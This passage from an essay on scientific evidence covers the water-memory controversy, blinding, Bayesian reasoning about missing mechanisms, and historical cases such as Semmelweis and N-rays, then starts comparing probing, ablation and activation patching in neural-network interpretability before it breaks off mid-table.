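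Ordinary histamine reduced activation by 23%, in line with earlier work. Six of the seven high dilutions had no significant effect, while the seventh, 10⁻²², inhibited activation by 5.7% (*p* = 0.018). At 10⁻²⁰, where two earlier studies had reported inhibition of 43% and 30%, there was practically none.

That *p*-value is weaker evidence than it looks. The statistical test ranks the differences between histamine and water, and with seven experiments it gives about 0.018 whenever all seven differences are in the same direction, whatever their size. The 23% effect has the same *p*-value. If histamine did nothing, the chance of all seven experiments agreeing at any one dilution would be 1 in 64, and the chance of this happening at least once across seven high dilutions would be about 10%. The effect was also no longer significant when the team compared the same data with untreated water or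 with the average of all the shaken waters.

The experiment also showed how a false effect could arise. Activation fell by about 0.6 percentage points from each row of the plate to the next, and the team could not explain why, even though they had kept differences in incubation time below a minute. The "effect" at 10⁻²² was 1.8 percentage points, the same as a shift of three rows. If a laboratory always put histamine in one part of the plate and water in another, this drift alone could produce a significant result. Randomising the positions removed the problem.

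The main weakness of the Berne study is its single donor, who may not have been sensitive to high dilutions. But it is hard to defend the earlier results as a group by appealing to donor differences, because even the direction of the effect varied between studies. At 10⁻²⁶, one study found significant inhibition and another found significant activation.

### The present state

A few positive reports followed. In 2009, Salvatore Chirumbolo and colleagues published a "controlled replication study" that used a different surface marker and reported inhibition by highly diluted histamine. A 2010 paper co-written by the physician Domenico Mastrangelo reported the same effect for adrenaline.

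Ennis, however, had become more doubtful. In *Basophil models of homeopathy: a sceptical view* (Ennis, 2010), she wrote that several laboratories had found some evidence of an effect, sometimes a small one, but that their methods were poorly standardised, as were those of conventional basophil studies. She wanted the laboratories to agree on a method and run one multi-centre trial to end the "never-ending story". Mastrangelo (2010), in *Sceptical views on homeopathy*, accused her of repentance and suggested that it was no accident that she still had her laboratory when Benveniste had lost his. His better argument was that others should repeat the adrenaline experiment. No laboratory appears to have run the trial that Ennis proposed.

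Research on high dilutions continues, but much of it no longer concerns basophils. *Molecular Signal Transfer of Highly Diluted Antibodies to Interferon-Gamma Regarding Kind, Time, and Distance of Exposition* (2024) looked for traces of an antibody in water's acidity, electrical conductivity and light absorption. *Interactions of Highly Diluted Arnica montana Extract with Water Across Glass Interfaces* (2025), from the same line of research, studied a plant extract. Both start from the idea that water in these experiments may hold "molecular information". The more the substances and measurements differ from those used in 1988, the less the new work shows about whether the 1988 result was right. *Pathological Water Science* describes that result as thoroughly debunked and attributes continued research on water memory partly to the homeopathy industry's desire for a scientific justification.

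### Signals from a computer

By 1992 Benveniste had moved on from basophils to isolated rodent hearts, in which visitors could watch blood flow through the coronary vessels change in real time. He had also moved on from dilution. *The history of the Memory of Water* (Thomas, 2007), an account by one of his collaborators, dates the first transfer of a molecular "signal" through an amplifier and electromagnetic coils to about 1991. By 1995 the laboratory was recording such signals on a computer and replaying them. Benveniste believed that molecules act on one another through electromagnetic signals, and that water exposed to a recording would behave as though it contained the substance. If so, a hospital could receive a drug over the internet. He called this "digital biology" and founded a company, DigiBio, to develop it.

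That prospect attracted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. It asked the physician Wayne Jonas to assemble a team to test the claim. Ives, who managed the work from day to day, describes it in *Evaluating Unusual Claims and Devices Using a Team Approach* (2002).

The experiment used two proteins, thrombin and fibrinogen, which form a clot when mixed. A thrombin inhibitor such as heparin slows the clotting, and Benveniste claimed that a recording of an inhibitor would slow it too. A robot built by DigiBio put a fresh vial of thrombin inside a coil for ten minutes, then mixed it with fibrinogen and timed the clotting. During the ten minutes, the computer played a recording of the inhibitor, a recording of plain water, or nothing. Each condition occurred twice per experiment. The computer randomized the order, and the operator did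 not learn it until the end.

The team agreed beforehand on what each possible result would mean. If only the inhibitor recording slowed the clotting, this would support Benveniste. If all three conditions differed, the coil might have a non-specific effect. If none differed, this would indicate no digital effect. Trial runs without any recordings were so consistent that four experiments would have been enough to detect a change of 20%.

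Benveniste's team then ran 21 experiments in the American laboratory, and the inhibitor recording slowed the clotting by 21 to 28%, a highly significant result. After the team went home, four other operators ran 22 more experiments, none of which showed any effect.

When the Americans reviewed the first 21 experiments, they found that the effect had appeared only when one member of Benveniste's team, Jamal Aissa, was running the robot. Jonas, Ives and colleagues published the study in 2006 as *Can specific biological signals be digitized?*, and a mailing-list message forwarded in Colvin (2006), *FWD (SK) Paper refuting Benveniste's digital biological signals*, quotes the details. The effect usually occurred when Aissa interrupted the robot to prepare part of the sample by hand. Of 16 experiments that the robot completed without interruption, only two showed an effect, both with Aissa present.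 None of the three experiments that he set up before leaving for the day showed an effect.

The team had taken unusual care over its relations with Benveniste. After *Nature*'s visit in 1988, the two sides had argued about shouting and magic tricks as well as the cell experiments. Jonas's team of seven therefore included Mitchell Hammer, a specialist in conflict resolution, to make sure the parties listened to one another. It also included a sceptic, Daniel Denman, a statistician and trained magician. The team bought the robot from DigiBio and hired Benveniste's group as consultants to install it and teach the method. Its stated aim was to replicate his experiment with his own equipment, and Ives stresses that it was not trying to prove or disprove the theory. Benveniste took part in the planning, and his team had a full chance to show that the apparatus worked before anyone else used it.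 These precautions made it much harder to blame the negative result on hostility or a badly assembled machine.

Benveniste continued to defend the claim. In a letter criticising the research plans of the US National Institutes of Health, Benveniste (2003) wrote that "thousands of experiments" had shown that his group could record and replay the signals of molecules. Before his death in 2004, he told the American team that he had seen similar differences between experimenters in his own laboratory, where some people consistently got digital effects and others got none or blocked them. If some people can block the effect, any result fits the theory unless somebody can say in advance who they are.

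### Who holds the code

Beauvais, who worked in Benveniste's laboratory, gives the fullest account of when these experiments worked. *Benveniste's Experiments and the So-Called "Water Memory" Phenomenon* (Beauvais, 2024) distinguishes external blinding from internal blinding, in which a colleague in the laboratory or an automatic device hides the labels.

Benveniste organised public demonstrations with external blinding to convince other scientists. Outside participants coded most of the samples and left the rest uncoded as a check. His team then tested all of them on rodent hearts and sent the results to the outsider who held the key. Beauvais prints the full sequences from seven demonstrations in 1996 and 1997, with 80 coded samples, so anyone can count the matches. The table compares these results with Beauvais's figures for internal blinding. A "change" means coronary flow altered, which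 should have happened with test samples but not controls.

| Who held the code | Controls that produced a change | Test samples that produced a change |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague or device in the laboratory, 1993–97 | 12% of 68 | 81% of 58 |
| An outsider, 1996–97 | 54% of 37 | 49% of 43 |

Under external blinding, 38 of the 80 samples gave the expected result, close to the 40 or so that chance would produce. Yet Beauvais recalls that the open samples, which the team prepared and tested alongside the coded ones, consistently gave the right answers. This is hard to reconcile with Benveniste's explanations, which included contaminated water, electromagnetic pollution and activity that jumped between tubes. Pollution would also have affected the tubes with visible labels. Beauvais adds that it might erase a test sample's activity, but it is harder to see how it would make a control active.

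The simplest explanation is that the internal blinding leaked. A colleague who knows the code and talks to the experimenter can unintentionally reveal it, or can influence which measurements the experimenter repeats and which runs the laboratory writes off as technical failures. Beauvais's figures don't show which of these happened, if any. Leaked blinding doesn't easily explain why, when the laboratory coded samples between a first and a second measurement, the two agreed more than 90% of the time. Either that code leaked as well, or some tubes did differ, for example through contamination. Neither possibility supports Benveniste's claim, because in the demonstrations the differences were unrelated to what the tubes were supposed to contain.

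Beauvais prefers a stranger explanation. He assumes that controls and test samples were physically identical, and that the experimenter and the heart formed a connected whole. Let *a*² and *b*² be the proportions of controls and test samples, and cos²θ and sin²θ the probabilities of no change and of a change. If labels and changes are independent, the probability of an expected pairing (a control with no change, or a test sample with a change) is

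*a*² cos²θ + *b*² sin²θ.

Beauvais accepts this for external blinding. For open tests and internal blinding he replaces it with

(*a* cosθ + *b* sinθ)²,

which has the form of the rule for interfering waves in quantum physics. With equal numbers of controls and test samples and a change half the time, the first formula gives ½ and the second gives 1. So the model turns chance results into perfect ones when the code stays in the laboratory.

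Few scientists accept Beauvais's model. He says himself that it contains no quantum physics, only mathematics of the same form. He adds the extra term, 2*ab* cosθ sinθ, to the expected pairings and subtracts it from the unexpected ones. This keeps the total probability at 1, but it gives no reason to think that hearts behave this way. The model also gives no physical reason why the correlation should disappear when an outsider holds the key but not when a colleague does, a pattern that a leak explains without assuming anything new.

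The data do not depend on the theory, however, and they come from a sympathetic insider who had no obvious reason to make Benveniste's demonstrations look worse than they were. He also sensibly advised in 2008 that anyone who studies high dilutions should compare results with and without blinding, and that an independent scientist should hold the blinding code.

### When the effect follows the experimenter

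If a sample causes an effect, any competent operator who tests it should see the effect. When the effect appears only when Davenas or Aissa runs the experiment, the operator must be contributing something, which could be an expectation, a contaminant, a way of choosing which runs to keep, or a skill the others lack.

The explanation most favourable to Benveniste is that the experiment requires skill. This is reasonable, since many real biological experiments fail in inexperienced hands. But a skilled operator should still succeed when only an outsider knows which samples are which, and the Clamart laboratory failed under those conditions in July 1988.

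Aissa's case is less clear. A computer had randomised the order and a robot timed the clotting, so the kind of biased reading possible with doubtful red cells cannot easily explain his results. But a computer in the same room held the order, so the blinding was internal in Beauvais's sense, and Aissa often did part of the work by hand. A better test would have kept him at the robot and had an outsider scramble the names of the sound files. If the clotting had still slowed only for the inhibitor recording, he would have had an ability worth studying.

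Ives considered other explanations. He noted that Aissa smoked, though never in the laboratory, and wondered about a form of human "bioenergy". He also planned to film the operators to look for systematic errors. The cause of Aissa's results remains unknown, but the study settled DARPA's practical question. The agency wanted a machine that could transmit biological activity, and this one didn't work without Aissa beside it.

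An effect that appears only with a particular sample, even under blinding, can still be an artefact. Ives sent coded samples of highly diluted glutamate, potassium chloride and water to a laboratory at MIT for nuclear magnetic resonance measurements. Only the glutamate sample gave two unexplained peaks, which surprised the staff so much that they had the manufacturer rebuild the instrument. In a note added to his talk in December 2002, Ives reported that the peaks came from a contaminant that had got into the glutamate during preparation. External blinding prevents people's expectations from affecting a measurement, but it doesn't rule out unintended differences between samples.

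### Agreement between connected laboratories

Supporters of high dilutions often count the laboratories that have found an effect. The count matters less if the laboratories can make the same mistake. Suppose that each of *k* laboratories makes an error of typical size σ, and that the errors of any two have a correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*,

so they provide as much information as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent laboratories. With a correlation of 0.5, five laboratories are worth 1.7 independent ones, and fifty are still worth slightly less than two. More repetitions average out the errors that are peculiar to each laboratory and leave the shared error where it was.

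The histamine studies shared researchers and a method. Belon and Jean Sainte-Laudy, who led much of the work, both co-wrote *Human basophil degranulation triggered by very dilute antiserum against IgE*, and Belon had first approached Benveniste in 1982 on behalf of Boiron, the homeopathic manufacturer. Sainte-Laudy also developed the flow-cytometric method that several other laboratories adopted. It identified basophils with a labelled anti-IgE antibody, which can itself activate them, so laboratories using the method could have shared the same error. Newer work has similar ties to manufacturers. Materia Medica Holding, a Moscow company that sells high-dilution medicines, supplied the original liquids for the 2024 study of antibodies to interferon-gamma.

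None of this proves that the positive results were wrong. Guggisberg and colleagues used much the same method, as an exact replication must, and thanked Ennis for her help. Their result is more persuasive partly because they fixed a known weakness by coding the samples and randomizing their positions, and partly because they worked at an institute for complementary medicine and had no wish for a negative result. Ives's team didn't want one either. Ives believed in homeopathy and told his audience that in his own laboratory a glutamate solution with no glutamate left in it had reduced brain damage in rats by nearly 60%.

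## How far a missing mechanism should lower belief

In June 1988, a reader of *Nature* had a paper with thirteen authors that reported a striking result without a mechanism. She did not yet know about the sealed envelopes or the repeat counts that agreed too well. Her belief in the effect should have depended on how probable it was beforehand and on how often laboratories report such a result when there is no effect. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

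### The calculation

Let *p*, the prior, be the probability before the report that the effect is real. Let *s* be the probability that the laboratory would report a positive result if the effect were real. Let *a*, the artefact rate, be the probability that it would report one if the effect were not real, because of chance, biased counting, contamination, discarded failures or anything else.

A positive report can come about in two ways. Either the effect is real and the laboratory reports it, which has probability *ps*, or the effect is not real and the laboratory reports it anyway, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. The probability that the effect is real, given the report, is the first number as a share of the total:

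P(real | report) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Assume that the laboratory would never miss a real effect, so that *s* = 1. The table gives three cases.

| Prior | Artefact rate | Belief after one positive report | Independent positive reports needed to pass 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5% | 0.002% | 6 |
| 10% | 5% | 69% | 2 |
| 10% | 50% | 18% | 8 |

For the first case, imagine a million claims as unlikely as this one. One is true, and the laboratory reports it. Of the other 999,999, 5% also lead to a positive report, or about 50,000, so only about one positive report in 50,000 is true. For the other two cases, imagine a thousand claims, of which 100 are true and all 100 are reported. At an artefact rate of 5%, the 900 false claims add 45 positive reports, so 100 of the 145 positive reports are true, or 69%. At a rate of 50%, they add 450, so 100 of the 550 are true, or 18%.

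The last column shows that a plausible claim tested with a poor method can need more independent positive reports than a nearly incredible claim tested with a good one. Each report multiplies the odds (the probability that the effect is real divided by the probability that it isn't) by 1/*a*, which is 20 at an artefact rate of 5% and 2 at 50%.

A missing mechanism matters mainly through its effect on the prior, *p*. Every real effect has a cause, so *p* can't be higher than the probability, *m*, that nature contains a cause that could produce the effect. When well-tested theory rules out such a cause, as with water memory, *m* is tiny and so is *p*. One in a million is a guess, but a reader who started with a prior a thousand times higher would still end up at only 2%.

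When the mechanism is merely unknown, our ignorance counts against the effect only to the extent that somebody should have found the mechanism by now. Let *d* be the probability that researchers would already have found it if it existed. Their failure to find it changes *m* to

*m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*).

Suppose *m* starts at 90%. If researchers have barely looked for a mechanism (*d* = 10%), as in a young field, *m* falls only to 89%, so the lack of a known mechanism is a very weak objection. If they have looked hard with good instruments (*d* = 90%), *m* falls to 47%.

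For a neural network, by contrast, *m* is 1 for anything it actually does, because its own arithmetic produces the behaviour. The doubt is about the particular mechanism that researchers propose. A prior of 10% may be fair for that mechanism, and researchers can estimate the artefact rate by running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

A field's record gives some guidance for setting priors like these, which can otherwise seem arbitrary. According to *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*, half or more of the drugs in large late-stage trials work better than older ones. Geneticists who tested candidate genes one or a few at a time claimed thousands of links to diseases, but only 1.2% of those held up in large studies.

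### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

With an artefact rate of 5%, five independent positive reports would raise the probability of a claim from one in a million to 76%. Benveniste pointed to agreement among five laboratories, which should have been enough to convince many chemists, except that the laboratories' reports were not independent.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained the problem with an example from parapsychology. In *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of his posthumous textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), he discusses an experiment that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. By chance, she should have made about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly made 9,410, nearly 26 standard deviations more.

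We can compare the hypothesis of chance with the hypothesis that Stewart had just enough telepathy to be right 25.36% of the time. The data are more probable under telepathy by a factor of *e*ⁿᴴ, where *n* is the number of trials and

*H* = *f* ln(*f*/*q*) + (1 − *f*) ln[(1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*)].

Here *f* is her success rate, 0.2536, and *q* is the chance rate, 0.2. *H* is only about 0.0085, but it is multiplied by 37,100 in the exponent, which gives a factor of about 10¹³⁶. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at about 10⁻¹⁰. If chance and telepathy were the only possibilities, he should have become certain of telepathy.

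He did not, because there are other ways to arrive at 9,410 correct guesses. Somebody may have made mistakes in the records, left out the days when Stewart did badly, or invented the data. She may have used a small mirror. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. Let *T* be the prior for telepathy and *D* the total prior for the kinds of deception that would produce such data about as easily as telepathy would. The data practically eliminate chance, which leaves

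P(telepathy | data) ≈ *T* / (*T* + *D*).

If the prior probability is Jaynes's 10⁻¹⁰ for telepathy (*T*) and one in a thousand for deception (*D*), belief in both rises a thousandfold, to one in ten million for telepathy and near certainty for deception. The ratio between them doesn't change, because both hypotheses predict the data equally well. Another 37,100 trials run in the same way would make chance still less believable but would not change that ratio.

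This explains why a more spectacular result can make readers more suspicious. If Stewart had guessed 25 cards out of 100 correctly, chance would have explained it well enough, and nobody would have had a reason to wonder whether mirrors were involved.

*D* can be investigated, so a sceptic can't dismiss every claim just by imagining a big enough *D*. Jaynes says that he and his student Larry Bretthorst developed a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Other scientists didn't believe them at first, and he thinks a 50% improvement would have been easier to believe. They gave away the computer programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data. External blinding could have given doubters a similar check on Benveniste's results. If his effect had survived it, biased counting would have become a much less plausible explanation.

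The same reasoning puts a ceiling on what repetition can achieve. Let *c* be the probability that all the laboratories share an artefact that always gives a positive result. However many of them report success, belief cannot rise above

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*].

With a prior of one in a million and *c* at 1%, the ceiling is 0.01%. Results from five laboratories are enough to bring the probability almost to that ceiling, so results from fifty would raise it very little further.

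Agreement can even count against a claim. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups. They assumed that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a badly run line-up, they assumed, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is badly run and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. It peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and drops to about 59% with ten, because ten witnesses at a well-run line-up would almost certainly have disagreed.

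Benveniste suggested that his effect might appear only a quarter of the time. If so, a long run of successes would be better evidence of an artefact that appears every time than of the effect.

### Fields with nothing to find

The physician and statistician John Ioannidis applied this kind of calculation to whole fields of research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, starts with *R*, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests. He adds the rate of chance false positives, α, usually 5%, and a bias term *u*. This is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers present as positive anyway, for example because they tried several analyses and published the best one. If studies never miss a real effect, his formula for the probability that a positive finding is true reduces to

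*R* / (*R* + α + *u* − *u*α).

This is Bayes' rule again, with an artefact rate of α + *u* − *u*α. If α is 5% and *u* is 10%, the artefact rate is 14.5%, nearly three times the usual significance threshold.

In his worked example, geneticists test 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. The study has a 60% chance of detecting each of those ten. A barely significant result raises the probability for a given variant from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. With a bias of 10%, the probability rises only to 4.4 in 10,000.

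In a comment on the paper, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false findings are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular because the model itself severely limits how much any study can show. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, depending on the type of research. He added that as chance errors shrink to nothing, this probability approaches a maximum of *R*/(*R* + *u*), the same ceiling as for a shared artefact. Whether *most* findings are false therefore depends on the values chosen for *R* and *u*, which nobody knows well for science as a whole.

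The paper's idea of a null field is more useful and doesn't depend on that dispute. Ioannidis uses the term for a field with no true effects to find. Without bias, the results in such a field would scatter around zero effect, so any consistent departure measures the bias. If no nutrient affected a certain cancer, but the literature linked sixty nutrients to it with relative risks of 1.2 to 1.4, those figures would show how large an effect the usual methods can report when none exists.

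Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis applied the idea to homeopathy in 2023. In the placebo-controlled trials they sampled, patients who took the remedies did better by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. They took this to be "the average impact of the bias present in the field", as quoted in the University of Marburg's *New Preprint on Uncovering Null Effects in Null Fields* (2023). The psychologist Edgar Erdfelder and colleagues then modelled one source of bias, which is that researchers publish some results only if they are significant. The university's *New publication about null effects* (2024) reports that this reduced the estimated benefit to 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16.

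Homeopathy trials provide direct evidence of such selection. A BMJ blog post on a study of these trials reports that more than a third of the registered trials remained unpublished and more than half of the published randomised trials had never been registered. The unregistered trials tended to show larger effects.

In 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 homeopathy trials with matched trials of conventional treatments. In both groups, the smaller and lower-quality trials showed greater benefits. Shang's team concluded that homeopathy's effects were compatible with placebo effects, but Discover Magazine called the paper bad news for conventional medicine too.

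Parapsychology can serve the same purpose for psychology. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Eight gave significant results, and the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations. If precognition doesn't exist, a psychologist using the normal methods of the time could find an effect of roughly that size where there was none, and it would be at least as large as many ordinary findings in psychology.

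Anyone who uses a null field in this way needs a separate reason to believe that it is null. Otherwise they are assuming there are no real effects in order to conclude that the reported effects are bias. Chemistry provides that reason for high dilutions, but not for all of homeopathy, since some remedies are diluted so little that they still contain plenty of the original substance. Davidson (2024), in a reply to this line of research, asks in his title whether homeopathy might instead be "effective psychotherapy". The long consultations may well help patients, but both groups in a placebo-controlled trial normally get them, so they can't explain a difference between the groups.

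### Handwashing, drifting continents and aspirin

Scientists have often been wrong to dismiss an effect that nobody could explain. Ignaz Semmelweis is the usual example. In the 1840s he worked at the maternity hospital in Vienna, where doctors and medical students staffed the First Clinic and midwives the Second. Childbed fever killed far more women in the First Clinic. The hospital assigned women to a clinic by the day they arrived. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson consider this arrangement almost as good as a randomised trial (*The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, 2025).

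In March 1847 a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died after a scalpel cut during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the bodies of the dead women. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaveric matter" from the dissecting room to the delivery room. By June he had the doctors washing their hands in a chlorine solution. Mortality in the First Clinic fell from 7.8% in the first five months of 1847 to 3.0% in the last seven. In 1848 it was 1.3%, about the same as in the Second Clinic.

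Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that the small amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. Both he and Johann Klein, Semmelweis's superior, attributed the early results to natural variation. This was plausible at first because childbed fever came in outbreaks, and in 1841 the monthly death rate had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%. If the deaths had been independent of one another, the fall in 1847 would have been about six standard deviations, and natural variation would have been a poor explanation. Klein's doubt was reasonable at the end of 1847, when only seven months of results existed, but much less so a year later.

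The mechanism was unknown, because nobody had yet established that microbes cause disease, but no well-tested theory ruled out a harmful substance on the hands. Levy's objection resembles the chemists' objection to high dilutions, but a dirty hand carries a great deal of material. Levy also assumed that this material could not multiply, but bacteria do multiply, and nobody has found a pattern in water that does.

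Doctors had good evidence that handwashing worked long before they had good evidence for why. The death rate fell when handwashing began and climbed back to 9.1% in 1854, when Semmelweis's successors applied it half-heartedly. His first theory, that the deadly matter came from corpses, was partly wrong. In late 1847, doctors examined a living woman with an infected cancer of the uterus and then other patients, who caught the fever and died. Lynøe and colleagues think Semmelweis would have done better to present handwashing as a procedure that worked, without his theory. Many clinicians adopted the washing while rejecting the explanation.

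Continental drift is a closer parallel, because geologists did have a physical argument against it. Alfred Wegener proposed that tidal forces and the Earth's spin drive continents through the ocean floor like icebreakers. According to *on the origin of continents*, in Works in Progress, geologists replied that this was impossible because the rocks were too soft. They were right, and Wegener's estimate that Greenland was moving ten metres a year was a hundred times too high. But their argument excluded only one way for continents to move. By about 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents of hot rock in the Earth's mantle could move them, and no established theory ruled this out.

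Historians disagree about how much the missing mechanism mattered to the rejection of continental drift. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* calls it the standard textbook explanation. Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, denies that American geologists rejected the theory for this reason. Pellegrini (2019) quotes the view that drift both lacked a convincing mechanism and was difficult to test. Most American geologists stayed unconvinced for three decades after Holmes proposed a mechanism, which supports Oreskes's view. They changed their minds in the 1960s because of evidence of movement, above all the matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. Satellites now measure the drift directly, at a few centimetres a year.

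Jaynes describes a case in which educated people thought they could rule out the effect itself. In the eighteenth century, people who knew some mechanics found the idea of stones falling from the sky preposterous. Then in 1803 stones fell at L'Aigle in France, and Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists studied the fragments. The sceptics had been overconfident, because Newton's mechanics allows a rock in space to hit the Earth. This is a good reason to check whether a theory excludes an effect or only makes it sound absurd.

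Drugs are the most common examples. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, points out that doctors used aspirin for about a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and that researchers still don't fully understand general anaesthesia. Theory didn't rule out a mechanism in either case. Both involve ordinary doses of chemicals, and people had known for millennia that alcohol and opium affect the mind and dull pain. For anaesthesia, the artefact rate was also close to zero, because a doctor is very unlikely to misjudge whether a patient lay still through an amputation. Aspirin's effect is smaller and depends on what patients report, so it makes sense to ask for placebo-controlled trials of aspirin.

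These examples show that a real effect often lacks a known mechanism. To judge a new claim, a reader needs to know how often claims without a known mechanism turn out to be real. To work that out, we would also have to count the unexplained effects that turned out not to be real, and people tend to forget those.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Philosophers of medicine have argued about a stricter rule since 2007, when Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what others now call the Russo–Williamson thesis. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), Williamson defends a version in which establishing a causal claim normally requires establishing both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated in the right way and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. Scientists need to establish only that such a mechanism exists, and can do so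 without knowing its details.

The thesis conflicts with the usual practice of evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials far above laboratory evidence about mechanisms. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013), Clarke, Gillies and colleagues argue that the two kinds of evidence complement each other and that neither should rank below the other.

Williamson's main argument is that correlations have many possible explanations, including bias, chance and a common cause, and that evidence about mechanisms helps rule these out. His example is a deliberately absurd trial that Leonard Leibovici published in 2001. In 2000 Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients hospitalized with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and somebody said a short prayer for one group. The patients in that group had already had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays,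 years before the prayer. Williamson argues that we would have to take this result seriously if only trials counted, but we don't because no known mechanism could carry an influence back in time.

In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer found only limited evidence in humans that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. Some years later there was little new evidence in humans, but laboratory research had revealed much more about how the acid causes tumours, and the agency judged the causal claim established.

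Howick replies that good trials can be enough without a known mechanism. If Vienna's doctors had acted on Semmelweis's figures without waiting for an explanation, many mothers would have lived. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors badly. Doctors gave heart patients antiarrhythmic drugs because irregular heartbeats can precede death and the drugs suppressed them, but controlled trials then showed that the treatment was useless or harmful. Howick cites an estimate that these drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

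Howick also thinks that we can reject the prayer trial because of its own flaws. Death rates did not differ significantly, the trial may not have specified the other outcomes in advance, and the differences were tiny. These criticisms are fair, but they probably don't explain why nobody believes the result. If a larger trial with outcomes fixed beforehand had found a bigger difference, most readers would have suspected the data, as Jaynes did with Mrs Stewart. Howick also suggests weighing the trial against everything else we know. That seems right, but what we know includes physics, so we would again be using evidence about mechanisms.

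The two sides are closer than they sound. Williamson accepts that trials can sometimes establish a causal claim without separate evidence about the mechanism. If enough good trials agree, the effect is large, and nothing suggests that a mechanism is impossible, then the trials show that some mechanism must exist. Howick finds this close to circular, but it isn't a problem under Bayes' rule. Since an effect needs a cause, evidence that raises *p* must also raise *m*, and if *m* starts out high enough, trials alone can establish the claim.

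It is hard to establish an effect through trials alone when *m* starts out extremely low, because the artefact rate would have to be even lower. Williamson prefers his rule to a Bayesian calculation because critics can call the Bayesian prior subjective. But his rule still requires someone to judge whether established science allows for a mechanism, and it cannot express degrees of doubt. Donald Gillies proposes a milder version that requires only a plausible mechanism. This version allows for the case of smoking, where population studies arguably established the link to lung cancer while the mechanism was still only plausible.

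In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026), Jones, Trofimov and colleagues respond to critics who fear that giving more weight to mechanisms would help drug companies sell treatments that don't work. One of the critics' examples is aducanumab, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved early, largely on evidence about mechanisms, and which its maker later abandoned. Jones and colleagues answer that trials and studies of mechanisms tend to have different biases, so each can reveal errors in the other, whereas adding more studies with the same bias does little good. Because repeating one kind of study can raise belief only so far, it helps to add a different kind, whether or not one accepts the Russo–Williamson thesis.

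*Evidential Pluralism in Medicine* (Wilde 2021) reports another objection, which bears more directly on neural networks. Raffaella Campaner and Maria Carla Galavotti object that dividing evidence into correlations and mechanisms leaves out evidence from manipulation, in which an investigator changes something and observes what follows. Doctors can do this to a patient only within narrow limits, whereas interpretability researchers can switch off almost any part of a network, restore it and repeat the experiment thousands of times.

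## What removing a component does and does not prove

Physicists used this kind of test long before neural networks existed. In the spring of 1903, René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, reported a new form of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He detected them by eye, as a very slight brightening of an electric spark or a phosphorescent screen. According to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, hundreds of papers soon followed, 26 of them by Blondlot. The rays reportedly passed through wood and metal but not water, and could be stored in a brick. Many physicists who repeated the experiments saw nothing, and Blondlot's supporters answered that those physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough.

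Robert Wood, an American physicist who had also seen no sign of N-rays, visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Hines reprints the letter Wood then sent to *Nature* in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. In one experiment, Blondlot believed that an aluminium prism bent the rays and spread them into a spectrum. The observer located the spectrum's bright points by moving a thin phosphorescent line through the beam. Wood removed the prism in the dark without telling anyone, and the observer went on finding the bright points in the same places.

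If the bright points had come from rays bent by the prism, they would have moved or disappeared when Wood removed it, so the reports must have had another source. Hines writes that this proved N-rays didn't exist. That is more than the missing prism can prove alone, because it tested only one way of detecting them, but Wood tried others too. He asked the observer to say when a hand was blocking the rays, and the observer was never right. A steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays, made a dim clock face look clearer, and the clock looked just as clear when Wood secretly substituted a piece of wood of the same size and shape. (One of his tests was weaker than it sounds. The observers misjudged three times out of three which way round the prism stood, but people who were guessing would do that one time in eight.)

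Interpretability researchers also remove and replace components, but their results are harder to interpret than Wood's because a neural network often has several routes from an input to the same output, whereas Blondlot's spectrum depended on a single prism.

### Reading, removing and moving an activation

Suppose that researchers want to know why a language model refuses harmful requests. The table shows what they can learn from three procedures.

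| Procedure | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read: train a probe on a layer's activations | The probe predicts refusal | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether later layers use it |
| Remove: ablate a component and run the model again | The model refuses less often | Refusal depends on the component under the tested conditions | What the component contributes, and whether the removal did general damage |
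| Move: copy an activation from a run with a refusal into a run without one | The model now refuses | The copied activation is enough to change the answer on the tested prompts | Whether the model normally refuses in this way |

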